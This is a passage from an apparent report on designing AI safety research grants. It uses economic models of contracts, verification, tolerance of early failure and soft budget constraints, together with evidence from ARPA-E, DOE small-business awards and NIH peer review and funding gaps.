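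Take a project that costs £200,000 a year and must finish within three years, with each stage again taking a year on average. The team's best offer depends on how much the funder values success:

| Value of success to the funder | What the team offers to report |
|---|---|
| Above about £1.34 million | Nothing |
| About £437,000 to £1.34 million | Only that it has finished, usually after a delay |
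| About £411,000 to £437,000 | That it has finished, at once, and whether it has a prototype by an agreed date |
| Below about £411,000 | Nothing, because the funder would refuse even if it could see everything |

The team offers a prototype deadline only when the project is barely worth funding and the team has no other way to persuade the funder to start. Even then, it picks a late date. If success is worth £420,000, the team proposes to report on the prototype after about 16 months, whereas a funder that could see the progress would stop funding after seven months if there was no prototype.

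In Senkov's model, the team knows no more than the funder at the start, so the funder cannot take the team's offer of an early, demanding checkpoint as a sign of confidence. The offer shows only that the team needed to make it. Real applicants usually know more about their own ideas than funders do, so their willingness to face an early test may still be some evidence of confidence.

Senkov justifies the team's power by citing fields such as quantum computing, where many investors compete for a few start-ups. AI safety funders are rarely in this position. A funder with as many applicants as the Alignment Project can set the reporting dates itself. If it asks teams to propose their own milestones, it gives up some of this advantage and may want to make the proposed dates earlier.

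### Reports a funder can check

A funder can run the team's code, check a formal proof with software, or pay another laboratory to repeat an experiment. It has no comparable way to check the team's claim that it now understands the problem much better, tried six approaches before choosing this one, or has nearly finished the difficult part.

Checking can be worth a lot when researchers might falsely claim progress. In the two-breakthrough example, the funder expects to gain about £57,000 from the best contract with unverifiable reports, but would expect about £200,000 if it could confirm the first breakthrough. It could then allow roughly 20 months for the first stage, stop with certainty if there had been no breakthrough by then, and give successful researchers any time left from that stage plus another year. The difference of more than £140,000 would pay for a lot of independent testing.

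In Li's model, being able to check a finding has no value, because the best contract is the same whether or not the researcher can support the finding with a laboratory record or a formal proof. Such evidence stops researchers from faking a finding, but they can still withhold evidence of a real one.

Before paying for verification, a funder needs to work out how the team might want to mislead it. If the next tranche depends on good news, the team may exaggerate its progress, and an independent check is useful. If good news would end or reduce the funding, the team may hide its progress, and the funder would do better to change the terms of the award.

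Many real reports combine the two problems. A team may truthfully report that its method caught eight test models and leave out the thirty it missed. Anyone who reruns the code on those eight will confirm the claim. The funder would learn more by choosing the test models itself, or by having the team's computers record every run in a log that the team cannot edit. A proof can mislead in a similar way. The checking program confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the assumptions describe a real AI system.

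Deception in research can also go undetected for a long time. Green and Taylor mention Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist whose university and funders failed to notice for years that he was falsifying data. Withholding results is more common and often legal. Li cites a survey of American life scientists in which about 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years.

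When both sides can see how a project is going, the agreement can be much simpler. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a project in which effort is hidden but progress is public. In the basic version, a series of short contracts works as well as a long one, and neither side has to make long-term commitments. The funder stops if progress falls too far behind. This supports renewable awards, but only for projects with a reliable public measure of how far they have left to go. The researcher in the model can also borrow and save freely to cover bad periods, which few people on short grants can do.

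### What a grant-maker could use

Few funders could end a project by lottery. In the two-breakthrough example, a funder would stop each project on probation with a probability of about 16% at each quarterly review, so it could roll a die and stop on a one. A public body would find it very hard to defend this to the researcher who lost their job, or to explain why it had cancelled a project it still believed in. The funder would also have to carry out the stop when the die came up one, which is a separate problem.

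Paying people to admit that they have made no progress is easier to defend. The payment looks very large in the example, but like the rents in the simpler model, it shrinks if the researcher benefits less from diverted money. If that money is worth a fifth of its amount to the researcher, the payment needed to prevent a false claim of progress falls from £293,000 to about £59,000. A funder that believes the false claim would spend £293,000 on another 17.6 months of research that nobody is doing. The £59,000 is about three and a half months of the project's normal funding, and a funder could offer it to support the researcher while they finish writing up and look for another job.

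This wind-down money makes failure more comfortable, so the reward for progress has to rise by the same amount. The funder also loses the projects that would have recovered during probation. But the arrangement needs no lottery, and a team that admits it is stuck does not have to dismiss its staff the following week.

A funder could also make the progress report slightly tedious to write. Green and Taylor found that requiring a little effort to report after the soft deadline helps the funder, even if honest and false reports take equal effort. Someone making a false claim always has to write the report, while an honest researcher may finish the whole project before it is due. The effort makes lying slightly less attractive, so the funder can allow a little more time after a report of progress. If the report takes £10,000 worth of effort, the extra time is about 18 days. A large reporting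 burden does more harm than good, because the funder has to compensate honest researchers for it. Monthly reports from the first day would lose the benefit, which comes from asking late and only once.

They also found that the funder does better if the first stage is moderately harder than the second, because the best contract gives the researcher more time for the first breakthrough. The advantage disappears if nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, because the project then effectively has only one stage. A team that can choose the order of its work would benefit from putting a demanding test before the prototype deadline and leaving the routine engineering until afterwards.

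The date of the soft deadline depends heavily on how much the funder trusts the researcher. If the researcher values diverted money at only a fifth of its amount, the deadline in the example moves from 7.6 months to just over three years. The time allowed after a report during probation and the monthly risk of termination do not change. For researchers who care this much about the problem, a three-year grant would end before the funder needed to ask about progress to maintain incentives. The model assumes the funder already knows the idea is good, and a funder who doesn't might still want to ask about that.

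## Tolerating early failure and carrying out a planned stop

A funder that agrees to stop a project whenever a die comes up one has to stop it when that happens. Funders also have to follow through at ordinary gates, because researchers plan around what they expect the funder to do. If researchers expect to lose funding after any early disappointment, they will avoid work that might disappoint. If they expect funding to continue regardless, they have no reason to do anything differently because of the gate. If they doubt that the later money exists, they will plan as though the award ended at the gate.

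### Why untried methods need protection

The team working on hidden abilities could spend its first year improving a detection method that other groups already use or trying one that nobody has tested. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice over two periods, which can be thought of as years. Each year ends in success or failure, and the funder sees only the outcome. The researcher can use the known method, try the new one, or do very little and hope to get lucky.

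Let p be the known method's chance of success in any year. The new method has a lower chance, e, in the first year, but if it succeeds then, its chance in the second year rises to q, which is higher than p. A researcher who tries the new method should keep it after a success and go back to the known method after a failure. The expected number of successes over the two years is

e + eq + (1 − e)p,

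compared with 2p for someone who uses the known method throughout. If p = 0.5, e = 0.4 and q = 0.9, trying the new method gives 1.06 successes and the known method gives 1. The new method is worth trying, although it will probably fail in the first year.

Now suppose that the known method costs the researcher £10,000 of effort a year and the new one costs £12,000. Doing very little costs nothing and has a 20% chance of success. The funder cannot fine anyone for failing.

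The researcher will not try the new method under one-year agreements. Let d be how much better off the researcher is after a first-year success than after a first-year failure, counting both the bonus and what they expect from the second year. The new method is 0.2 more likely to succeed than doing very little, so it is worth the effort only if 0.2d is at least £12,000, which makes d at least £60,000. But the known method is cheaper and 0.1 more likely to succeed than the new one, so the researcher will prefer the new one only if d is −£20,000 or lower, meaning that they gain at least £20,000 by failing. No value of d meets both conditions, so the researcher will use the known method if early success is rewarded enough, and will otherwise do very little, even if early failure is rewarded.

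A two-year agreement can work because the second year's result is evidence of what the researcher did in the first. A researcher whose new method succeeded in year one has a 90% chance of succeeding again, while one who used the known method has a 50% chance. A bonus for two successes is therefore worth more to the researcher who took the risk of trying the new method.

Manso's formulas give the cheapest contract for this example. The funder pays nothing for a first-year success, about £62,000 for success in both years, and about £33,300 for success in the second year after failure in the first. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The contract costs the funder about £32,300 on average. A fixed bonus for every success could also persuade the researcher to try the new method, but it would have to be £46,700 and would cost about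 £49,500 on average.

The researcher has to trust the funder to pay the £62,000. After a good first year, both sides know the new method is promising, and a bonus of about £17,100 would be enough to make the researcher use it again. If the funder could rewrite the terms then, it would offer the smaller amount. A researcher who foresaw this would do very little in the first year, because they would expect to gain more in the second year after a failure than after a success.

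Sometimes the funder should pay for the failure itself. In Manso's illustrative numbers, a first-year failure is 1.4 times as likely with the new method as with the known one, while two successes in a row are only 0.84 times as likely. An early failure is therefore better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried something new. If the new method also takes much more effort, the best contract pays for early failure and adds a large reward for two successes so that the researcher doesn't fail on purpose.

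A threat to stop funding after a bad first year can help or hurt. In the example, the researcher is mainly tempted to do very little, and the threat makes that riskier, so the bonus for two successes falls from £62,000 to about £57,000. If the new method cost the researcher £22,000 of effort instead of £12,000, the researcher would mainly be tempted to use the known method. The threat would then raise the bonus from about £137,600 to £143,600, because the known method is also the safer way to avoid being stopped.

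For AI safety grants, the second case is probably more common. Open Philanthropy worried in 2017 that researchers would carry on with work they would have done anyway, which is a different problem from idleness. A strict first-year gate would make that problem worse if the familiar work reliably produces results they can show.

In Manso's model, the researcher also needs feedback on the first year to decide whether to go back to the known method, but is not punished for poor early results. A funder could hold a demanding scientific review at month twelve and promise that the result would not affect the second year's money.

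### Howard Hughes investigators and a lemonade stand

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for this effect among American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appoints investigators for five years and usually renews them at least once. It chooses people instead of projects, so an investigator can drop an idea that isn't working and start another without asking permission. The comparison group was scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on NIH grants, which were typically shorter, paid for a defined project, and were difficult to renew after a failure.

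The study compared how the work of 73 HHMI investigators and 393 prize winners changed, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators before their appointment. The appointment raised an investigator's output of papers by about 39%, and of papers in the top 1% by citations by about 96%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. More highly cited papers and more poorly cited ones would be expected from people taking bigger risks, and the investigators' research also moved further from their previous topics.

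These effects are large, but they come from a whole funding regime: HHMI investigators had longer terms, gentler first reviews, more freedom to change direction, more detailed feedback and a very prestigious title. The comparison doesn't isolate what would have happened if HHMI had reviewed its investigators after two years and kept everything else the same. HHMI may also have been good at choosing scientists who were about to do their best work, and adjusting for past achievements can't fully remove that bias.

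In a laboratory experiment, Ederer and Manso (2013, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*) varied only how subjects were paid. Subjects ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. Each received a letter from the previous manager recommending the business district, with a recipe that had worked well there. The manager had never tried the other locations. The school was the most profitable location but needed a very different recipe, so a subject who moved there with the old recipe would probably do badly at first.

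Ederer and Manso randomly assigned subjects to one of five payment rules. The table gives the share of subjects who had set up at the school by the final period. The experimental currency was the franc, worth one US cent.

| Payment rule | Subjects | At the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a period | 51 | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 80% |
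| The same, but the experiment ends after period ten if profits so far are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% |
| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone it stops | 78 | 65% |

Subjects who earned half of all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. In the first ten periods they chose another location only 51% of the time, compared with 82% for subjects paid only on later profits. Subjects on a fixed wage could also explore without losing money, but they were less systematic: 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid on later profits. These results match the model, in which a researcher needs both the freedom to fail early and a reason to succeed later.

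The last three rows are the most useful for a funder considering a gate. Adding a test at the halfway point cut the share at the school from 80% to 45%, and a small payment to those who failed the test reversed a little over half of that drop. Since only the rule differed, the test very probably caused the drop.

The size of the effect is weaker evidence about research grants. Ederer and Manso chose a threshold that subjects could reach without leaving the business district, and they point out that the harm depends on this. A threshold that a team could reach only by trying something new might even encourage exploration. Subjects also learned their profits after every period and could find the best location within an hour. A team with a five-year question gets no such feedback, and someone risking a career may be more cautious than a subject who stood to earn about $24.

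### When continuing is the sensible mistake

Over-cautious funders do stop projects when they have threatened to, but many other funders fail to. Once the first year's money is spent, the decision to continue depends only on what the remaining money will buy, so a funder can easily justify continuing a project it should never have started. Economists call this a soft budget constraint when applicants can count on the funder being unable to stop. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the idea to explain why loss-making firms in socialist economies kept operating when their managers knew that the state would cover the losses.

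Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed how this can happen without any political pressure. Suppose every project costs £100,000 a year. Capable teams can do a quick project, which finishes in one year. Weak teams can do only a slow one, which takes two years and isn't worth the total cost. The funder cannot tell the teams apart when they apply, but at the end of the first year it can see who has finished. (The last row of the table, in thousands of pounds, becomes relevant shortly.)

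| Project | Total cost | Value when finished | Gain if funded from the start | Gain from paying for year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | 150 | 50 | Already finished |
| Weak and slow | 200 | 130 | −70 | 30 |
| Excellent and slow | 200 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

Stopping the weak project at month twelve loses £100,000, while finishing it loses £70,000, so at that point the funder rightly finishes it.

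The damage happens earlier, when weak teams decide whether to apply. Suppose they benefit from finishing a project but would be worse off starting one that is stopped after a year, because they would lose time and harm their reputation. If they believed the funder would stop their projects, they wouldn't apply. If half of the possible applicants are capable, the funder would then gain an average of £25,000 per possible applicant. If nobody believes the funder will stop projects, the weak teams apply too, and the funder loses an average of £10,000 per possible applicant. It would do better to close the programme, which would leave the capable teams without funding.

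The project in the earlier discussion of options could also be worth continuing even though it was not worth starting. Dewatripont and Maskin add that applicants can predict what the funder will do, so a funder that makes each decision sensibly as it comes up can attract worse applications.

Dewatripont and Maskin show that a funder is even more willing to continue a project if it counts the benefits to the people running it as well as its own return. A charity or government department is likely to care what happens to a team's staff, and the team will know this. The survey *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* covers a series of models built on this failure to commit to stopping, including some that explain the lack of innovation in centralised economies.

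The model's remedy is to divide the money between funders. The first funder has enough for only one year, so a slow team must find a second funder. A project is worth more if its funder supervises it carefully, but the second funder cannot see how careful the first has been and will want a share of the result in return for its money. The first funder then keeps less of the result, so it supervises less. If this reduces the value of the finished project from £130,000 to £90,000, nobody will pay £100,000 to complete it. The weak team can foresee this, so it doesn't apply.

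The threat to stop funding is believable because the first funder has no spare money when the decision arrives. A large foundation that had already committed its whole annual budget could be in the same position. AI safety funders are often in a different position because they talk to each other, give to one another and support the same organisations. A second funder that trusts the first one's opinion of a team may well agree to rescue it.

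Venture capitalists stage their investments partly so that they can stop, but they still find stopping difficult. *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (Guler, 2007) combined interviews with data on American venture capital investments. Firms became less likely to abandon a company as they joined more of its funding rounds, even when the prospects of a good return were declining. If this were only because better companies survive to later rounds, the prospects should have been improving. Guler attributed the pattern to social and political pressures. Partners had to persuade colleagues to drop an investment that someone in the firm had championed, and they worried about what their co-investors and the people whose money they managed would think.

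A grants officer who recommended a project two years ago, helped improve the proposal and likes the team may keep supporting it even when the next payment is a waste. The funder in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, by contrast, continues only when the next payment is worth making.

Some of this reluctance to stop could be useful, however. Manso points out that the venture capitalists who decide whether to stop are paid mainly through a share of any profits. They have little to lose from keeping a doubtful company alive and a lot to gain if it recovers, so they continue for longer than their investors might like. In Manso's model, a commitment to continue past the point where stopping looks better can persuade people to try something new. Nobody can tell from the late stops alone whether Guler's firms were wasting money or keeping a useful promise, because that depends on what the founders would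 have done under a stricter investor.

### When the later money does not arrive

Researchers may also lose their funding for reasons unrelated to their work. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and quickly became a major supporter of AI safety research. On 10 November 2022, as the exchange collapsed, the fund's staff resigned together and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

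Grantees waiting for payment had to find money elsewhere or give up their plans, however good their research was. Open Philanthropy, the funder most able to replace the lost grants, invited applications from affected grantees in its areas of interest. But the collapse also changed how much money it expected to be available for such work, and it paused most new commitments in the area while it reconsidered its standards.

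Grantees who had already received their money were safer, though not completely safe. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to align advanced AI systems, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023 FTX's bankruptcy managers sought information about $6.5 million that the company had paid to the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Paying a grant in full at the start would have protected a team from losing its next tranche, but not from uncertainty about whether it could spend the money.

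The Alignment Project's second round now looks unlikely, and ARIA cancelled a phase of its Safeguarded AI programme. These cases are much less extreme, but a researcher deciding what to work on will take both into account. All the bonuses in Manso's contract arrive in the second year. If the researcher thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the funder will not pay them, each has to be a quarter larger to compensate. If the researcher doesn't believe any promise of later money, the contract works like a series of one-year agreements, and the researcher will choose the known method at best.

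A funder that stops a project at a gate can explain what it expected and what it saw. If a funder disappears, or drops a programme because its priorities have changed, researchers learn only that future funding is uncertain. They may respond by choosing work they can finish before the next payment is due. Funders would then see short projects finish on time, and might conclude that their schedules were working.

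### Combining protection with a real threat

Protecting researchers who try new methods and deterring weak projects require opposite treatment of a team with no results after a year, and a funder may not be able to tell which kind of team it has. In Manso's model, the researcher does not know whether the new method will work and needs to be able to fail without much harm. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a team with a poor project already knows it is poor, and will be deterred from applying only if being stopped would hurt.

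They may also look the same as a very good team. Dewatripont and Maskin let capable teams choose the excellent slow project in the last row of the table, which a funder cannot distinguish from a weak project until it is finished. If a strict funder assumes that every unfinished project is weak, capable teams will choose quick projects, and only weak projects will be left unfinished. The assumption is then self-confirming, even if nearly all applicants are capable.

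With half of the applicants capable, a funder that stops every unfinished project still gains £25,000 on average for each one. A funder that everyone expects to continue attracts excellent slow projects along with weak ones, and gains £65,000. Tolerance is better at these values as long as at least about a third of applicants are capable. (This leaves out the effect of the mixture on how carefully the funder supervises.)

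A funder can therefore be more patient if it is more selective at the start. HHMI does roughly this by choosing scientists with excellent records and then giving them a long time. The approach relies on the initial selection for much of the screening that a gate would otherwise provide. It suits established researchers better than newcomers with unusual ideas, who have no record to judge.

Severance pay, which Manso's model allows and which recovered part of the lost exploration in the lemonade experiment, has to be moderate. For example, a weak team that is stopped after a year might lose time and reputation worth £15,000. Severance worth £10,000 to the team would make an honest failure less frightening and still leave the weak team worse off for applying, but £20,000 would give it a reason to apply even if it were certain to be stopped. A funder that wants to be generous could pay for things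 that are useful mainly to people who did the work, such as time to write up a negative result or release their code.

Another design guarantees funding for an initial period, followed by a firm gate. Manso gives the example of academic departments, which usually cannot dismiss researchers for several years before the tenure decision. Green and Taylor's soft deadline also begins with guaranteed funding, though for a different reason. In the imagined £1 million project, the funder might guarantee two years and decide on the third at month 24. If it stopped the project then and paid for a six-month wind-down at the usual rate, it would save £175,000. A gate at month 12 without a wind-down would save £700,000 on every project it stopped, but fewer projects might be worth starting.

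The funder can also judge what the team tried, separately from how it turned out. Manso finds that a funder with even an imperfect signal of what the researcher did should use it together with the results, relying on it more as it becomes more accurate. A reviewer who knows the field might read the code and the failed experiments and conclude that the team gave a risky idea a fair test. The agreement could then protect such a team from being stopped for a bad first-year result, while still letting the funder stop a team that had quietly gone back to the familiar method. Judging this requires a much more careful review than checking a milestone.

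Funders could reduce the reluctance Guler describes by giving the final decision to someone who did not choose the project and will not have to defend the choice. That person would be less attached to the team but would also know less about it, so the original grants officer should probably supply evidence without voting. A fixed budget for continuations would also help, because supporting a weak project would then mean refusing a better one. Neither measure completely solves the problem Dewatripont and Maskin describe, because an impartial person may still find that finishing a poor project is worth the remaining cost.

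Telling researchers that failure is acceptable may not convince them. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the team's experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win acceptance within the bank and feared that too many failures would prevent it. The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%, but that would not have removed the reason for the team's caution. A research funder might do better to renew a few teams whose risky first projects had failed, and to let other applicants know.

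Money for later stages also needs protection from the funder's own troubles. A funder could pay it at the start to an independent organisation, with written instructions to release it if the project passes its gate and otherwise return it or spend it on other research. The funder could then neither spend the money on a new priority nor easily add more to rescue a weak project. This would have helped FTX grantees whose money had left the company before it collapsed, although creditors might still have tried to recover it. However, this arrangement ties up the second-stage money for every project, including those that will fail, so the funder can start fewer projects than if it kept one reserve for all of them.

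## How interim reviews have worked in other research funding

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a funder inside the US Department of Energy, protects the money for later stages without an outside trustee. It commits the full amount for a project at the start, often for three years, because Congress could cut the agency's budget to zero in any year. Its staff review the work every quarter and can still end it early. ARPA-E has also let researchers study its internal records, which show what a funder does at a review when the money for later stages is already committed.

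### What ARPA-E does at its quarterly reviews

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used these records to study how programme directors, who choose and manage projects, changed those projects while they were running. Most of the detailed numbers appear in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review by the National Academies, the main US advisory body on science. Goldstein and Kearney worked as consultants on that review, which covers 440 completed projects from the agency's first six years. The average award was $2.3 million, and planned project lengths ranged from six months to four years. Before work began, each team agreed technical milestones with its programme director, some of which were go/no-go points.

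ARPA-E ended 25 of the 440 projects early, or just under 6%. In 2014, its acting director gave a similar figure, 18 of 362, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*, though the 362 probably included projects that were still running.

Programme directors changed milestones far more often than they stopped projects. At least 45% of projects gained or lost a milestone, and 17% did so at least once a year on average. The true numbers are probably higher, because the agency's database did not reliably record changes to an existing milestone's target or date. The average project also received $0.2 million more than its original budget and ran half a year longer than planned.

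When a team missed a milestone, the programme director tried to find out why, and might then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If the team had met it easily, the director might make later ones harder. The reviews therefore served mostly to renegotiate the project every three months.

Each quarter the director also rated the project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed major milestones and might not recover. Directors rated projects green in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The table shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

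| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A red rating was a strong sign of trouble in the next quarter but a much weaker sign of trouble a year later. If a project's next rating depended only on its current one, a red project would have a 26% chance of being red a year later and a 28% chance of being green. A green project would have a 7% chance of being red. Red projects were probably in more trouble than these figures suggest, because projects that ARPA-E ended drop out of the table. But some of the recoveries may have come from easier milestones. The National Academies could not tell from the data whether changing a milestone improved a project's rating.

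Nearly all the projects that ARPA-E ended, 22 of the 25, were rated red in their last quarter. But 39% of projects had been red at some point, so a red rating usually didn't lead to a stop. ARPA-E had no rule that ended a project after a set number of red quarters in a row, and some projects that had been red for several quarters recovered and ran to the end. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) report in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that directors expanded budgets and timelines more often than they cut them, and tended to give more money to projects with good ratings. But Goldstein and Kearney found that, overall, changes responded more to poor performance than to strong.

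It is hard to say whether 6% is too few. The directors may have chosen good projects or repaired bad ones, or they may have been reluctant to stop work they had championed, like the venture capitalists in Guler's study. Staff turnover gives a rough test. Programme directors usually serve for three years, and 70% of projects changed director at least once. If directors were continuing weak projects out of attachment, their replacements should have ended more of them, but the National Academies found no relationship between a change of director and early termination. But with only 25 terminations, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference.

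Some evidence suggests that directors cut the right projects. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects whose budget or timeline was cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. For example, a $3 million project cut to $2 million would tend to produce less than one planned at $2 million. This would make sense if directors were cutting weak projects. But the cut itself could explain part of the difference, because a team that loses its third year may also lose the time it had planned for writing up results.

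ARPA-E took a lot of risk when choosing projects. About half of the projects it funded would have been rejected if the agency had ranked applications by reviewers' scores. Among applications with the same average score, directors were more likely to choose those the reviewers disagreed about. Goldstein and Kearney argue that active management can make such risk-taking more productive, which fits the idea that a funder's right to stop projects makes doubtful ones worth starting. The records can't confirm that idea, because they include no similar projects that ran without reviews. They also cover only the agency's early years. According to ExecutiveGov, ARPA-E has now funded more than 1,000 projects and still reviews milestones quarterly.

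### Small grants followed by large ones

The Department of Energy awards small-business grants in two phases. Phase 1 pays $150,000 for early testing. A year after winning it, a firm may apply for Phase 2, which pays $1 million for later-stage demonstration. Howell (2017) notes in slides on the programme that the government takes no share of the company and does no monitoring. The arrangement is therefore closer to a short award and renewal than to a go/no-go decision.

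Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, measured how the awards affected the firms that won them. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a line. A firm just above the line should be much like one just below it, apart from the award, so a sharp difference in their later outcomes is good evidence of the award's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. According to Howell's (2019) report for the department, the data cover 1995 to 2013 and come from two of its offices, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and one for fossil energy.

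Winning a Phase 1 award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital, from 10% to 19%, according to Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier version of the study. The award also had large positive effects on patents and revenue, and helped firms that were short of money the most. Howell found that the much larger Phase 2 award had no measurable effect on a firm's chance of receiving venture capital, and only a modest effect on patenting for its size.

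The Phase 1 award probably had this effect because it paid for a prototype, which gave investors something to judge. Howell thinks a seal of approval from the award is unlikely to explain the result. If the prototype made the difference, most of the benefit came from an early test whose results other people could use, and much less came from the department's decision about the next stage.

The comparison is useful for deciding how to divide a budget because it measures the effect on firms near the funding cutoff, the firms that would gain or lose if the budget changed. Six or seven Phase 1 awards cost as much as one Phase 2 award and, at the measured rate, would lead about 0.6 more firms to raise venture capital. The calculation leaves out benefits to anyone other than the funded firms, and Cohen (2026), in *America's Seed Fund*, reports evidence that the department's small-business awards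 also stimulate innovation by other firms in related fields.

Phase 2 may work better than it appears to, or might work better for a different group of firms. Only Phase 1 winners can apply, and a firm whose prototype has attracted an investor needs a government grant less. The remaining applicants may be firms that investors turned down. A research funder with an open renewal could have the same problem, since its most successful grantees may have moved on to other funders or to jobs in industry.

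Officials may have ranked the Phase 2 applicants well even though the awards had a weak effect, because the best firms might have done equally well without the money.

### How well reviewers' scores predict results

Few funders can measure how often their interim reviews stop the right projects, because stopped projects usually produce no results to compare with those that continued. A cautious reviewer who stops every unusual project could therefore have an excellent record.

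The largest body of evidence on reviewers' accuracy comes from the NIH, where panels of scientists score applications and other researchers have compared those scores with later publications. Renewals are the closest match to an interim review, because the panel can see what the team did with its previous grant. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) describes an analysis of more than 400 renewal applications at one NIH institute. The analysis found no correlation between the panel's score and how much the funded teams later published.

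Fang and colleagues analysed 102,740 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 that had peer-review scores in the best 20%. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in how often other scientists cited the resulting papers. If one grant were picked from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

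A gate this inaccurate would be useless for the £300,000 project in the earlier discussion of options. If it passed half of all projects, it would pass roughly 53% of those that would succeed and 47% of those that would fail. A project rejected at the gate would still have an 18% chance of success, just above the 17% needed to justify further funding.

However, looking only at funded grants makes reviewers seem less accurate than they are. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give the example of a screening test for trainee pilots. Among all applicants, test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training, which is very good. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test had already removed most of the people who would have failed, so those left differed less in ability. In these terms, a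 test that explains about 41% of the variation among all applicants explains only about 3% among those it selects. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH funded 17% of the 39,337 new applications they studied, so its scores face a similar problem. (Both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of these reviews, and had an obvious interest in the answer.)

Reviewers appear better at predicting a grant's results when the sample includes grants with worse scores. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants, including some that scored too poorly to win funding today. According to the National Academies, a score that was worse by one standard deviation was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the researcher's past grants and papers. Reviewers' scores therefore seem to add information beyond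 the researcher's record.

These findings are compatible, because reviewers can probably recognise weak projects but have great difficulty ranking the good ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and then choose among them at random or by its own priorities. An interim review may similarly find the few projects in serious trouble but add little if the funder has to choose the best half of a group of projects that are all doing reasonably well.

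Any study of interim reviews would also face the problem that funders often improve a project after reviewing it. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH institutes funded projects with smaller budgets and shorter timelines than the applicants had proposed, and changed the ones with worse scores most, so the scores were for projects that nobody carried out as proposed. Similarly, if a reviewer notices a flaw at month twelve and persuades the team to fix it, the project may succeed and make the reviewer's bad rating look wrong. ARPA-E's directors intervened so often that their ratings would be very hard to assess as predictions.

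Citations are also a poor measure of whether research was worth funding. Lindner and Nakamura point out that scientists tend to cite papers that support their own arguments, and that other researchers have failed to reproduce some very highly cited findings. The small correlation that Fang and colleagues found may have arisen partly because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition pushed the scores of funded grants towards the top. For long-horizon research, checking a reviewer's judgement against citations after a few years comes close to comparing one early judgement with another.

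Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores. None of the NIH studies does this, so they do not give a funder a reliable pair of pass rates for the formula.

### The cost of a gap, even after a yes

A renewal process can do damage even when the grant is renewed. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied laboratories whose main NIH grant, an R01, had come up for renewal after four or five years. About 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year, and the study includes only the successful ones. In more than a fifth of these, the new money arrived over 30 days after the old grant ended.

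Tham and colleagues linked the grants to university payrolls and then to tax, employment and census records. They compared how careers changed in laboratories with and without a funding gap, before and after the grant was due to end. In laboratories that depended on a single R01, a gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted for at least five years. About half of these people appear to have left the country, and most published less afterwards.

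The interruptions hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers most. Their chance of having no US job rose by 6.1 percentage points, while faculty members' jobs were unaffected. Among people who kept working in the United States, those from interrupted laboratories earned 20% less than their counterparts, which suggests that funding gaps don't mostly push scientists into better-paid jobs.

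A project can lose more people than these figures indicate, because a postdoctoral researcher who moves to another university still has a job but has left the team. The researchers also interviewed six laboratory heads, one of whom described a technician who found another job because of the uncertainty and had already started it when the grant came through. When people leave this way, the funder gets less from the renewal than the reviewers approved.

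Funding gaps showed no effect on employment or earnings in laboratories with several R01 grants. This makes it more likely that the gaps caused the losses in the other laboratories, since a general decline in the field would probably have affected both groups. The results also held when Tham and colleagues adjusted for how many times a team had resubmitted its renewal application, a rough measure of how good reviewers thought it was.

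Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. When the money runs out, a laboratory doesn't know whether it will wait five weeks or lose the grant, so people may leave before the length of the delay becomes clear. To avoid this, a funder has to decide on renewal before the old money ends or guarantee salaries until it decides. Emergency support after two months would come too late for many staff. Under a contractual gate like ARPA-E's, by contrast, a slow review doesn't automatically stop the payments.

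### What researchers say about longer grants

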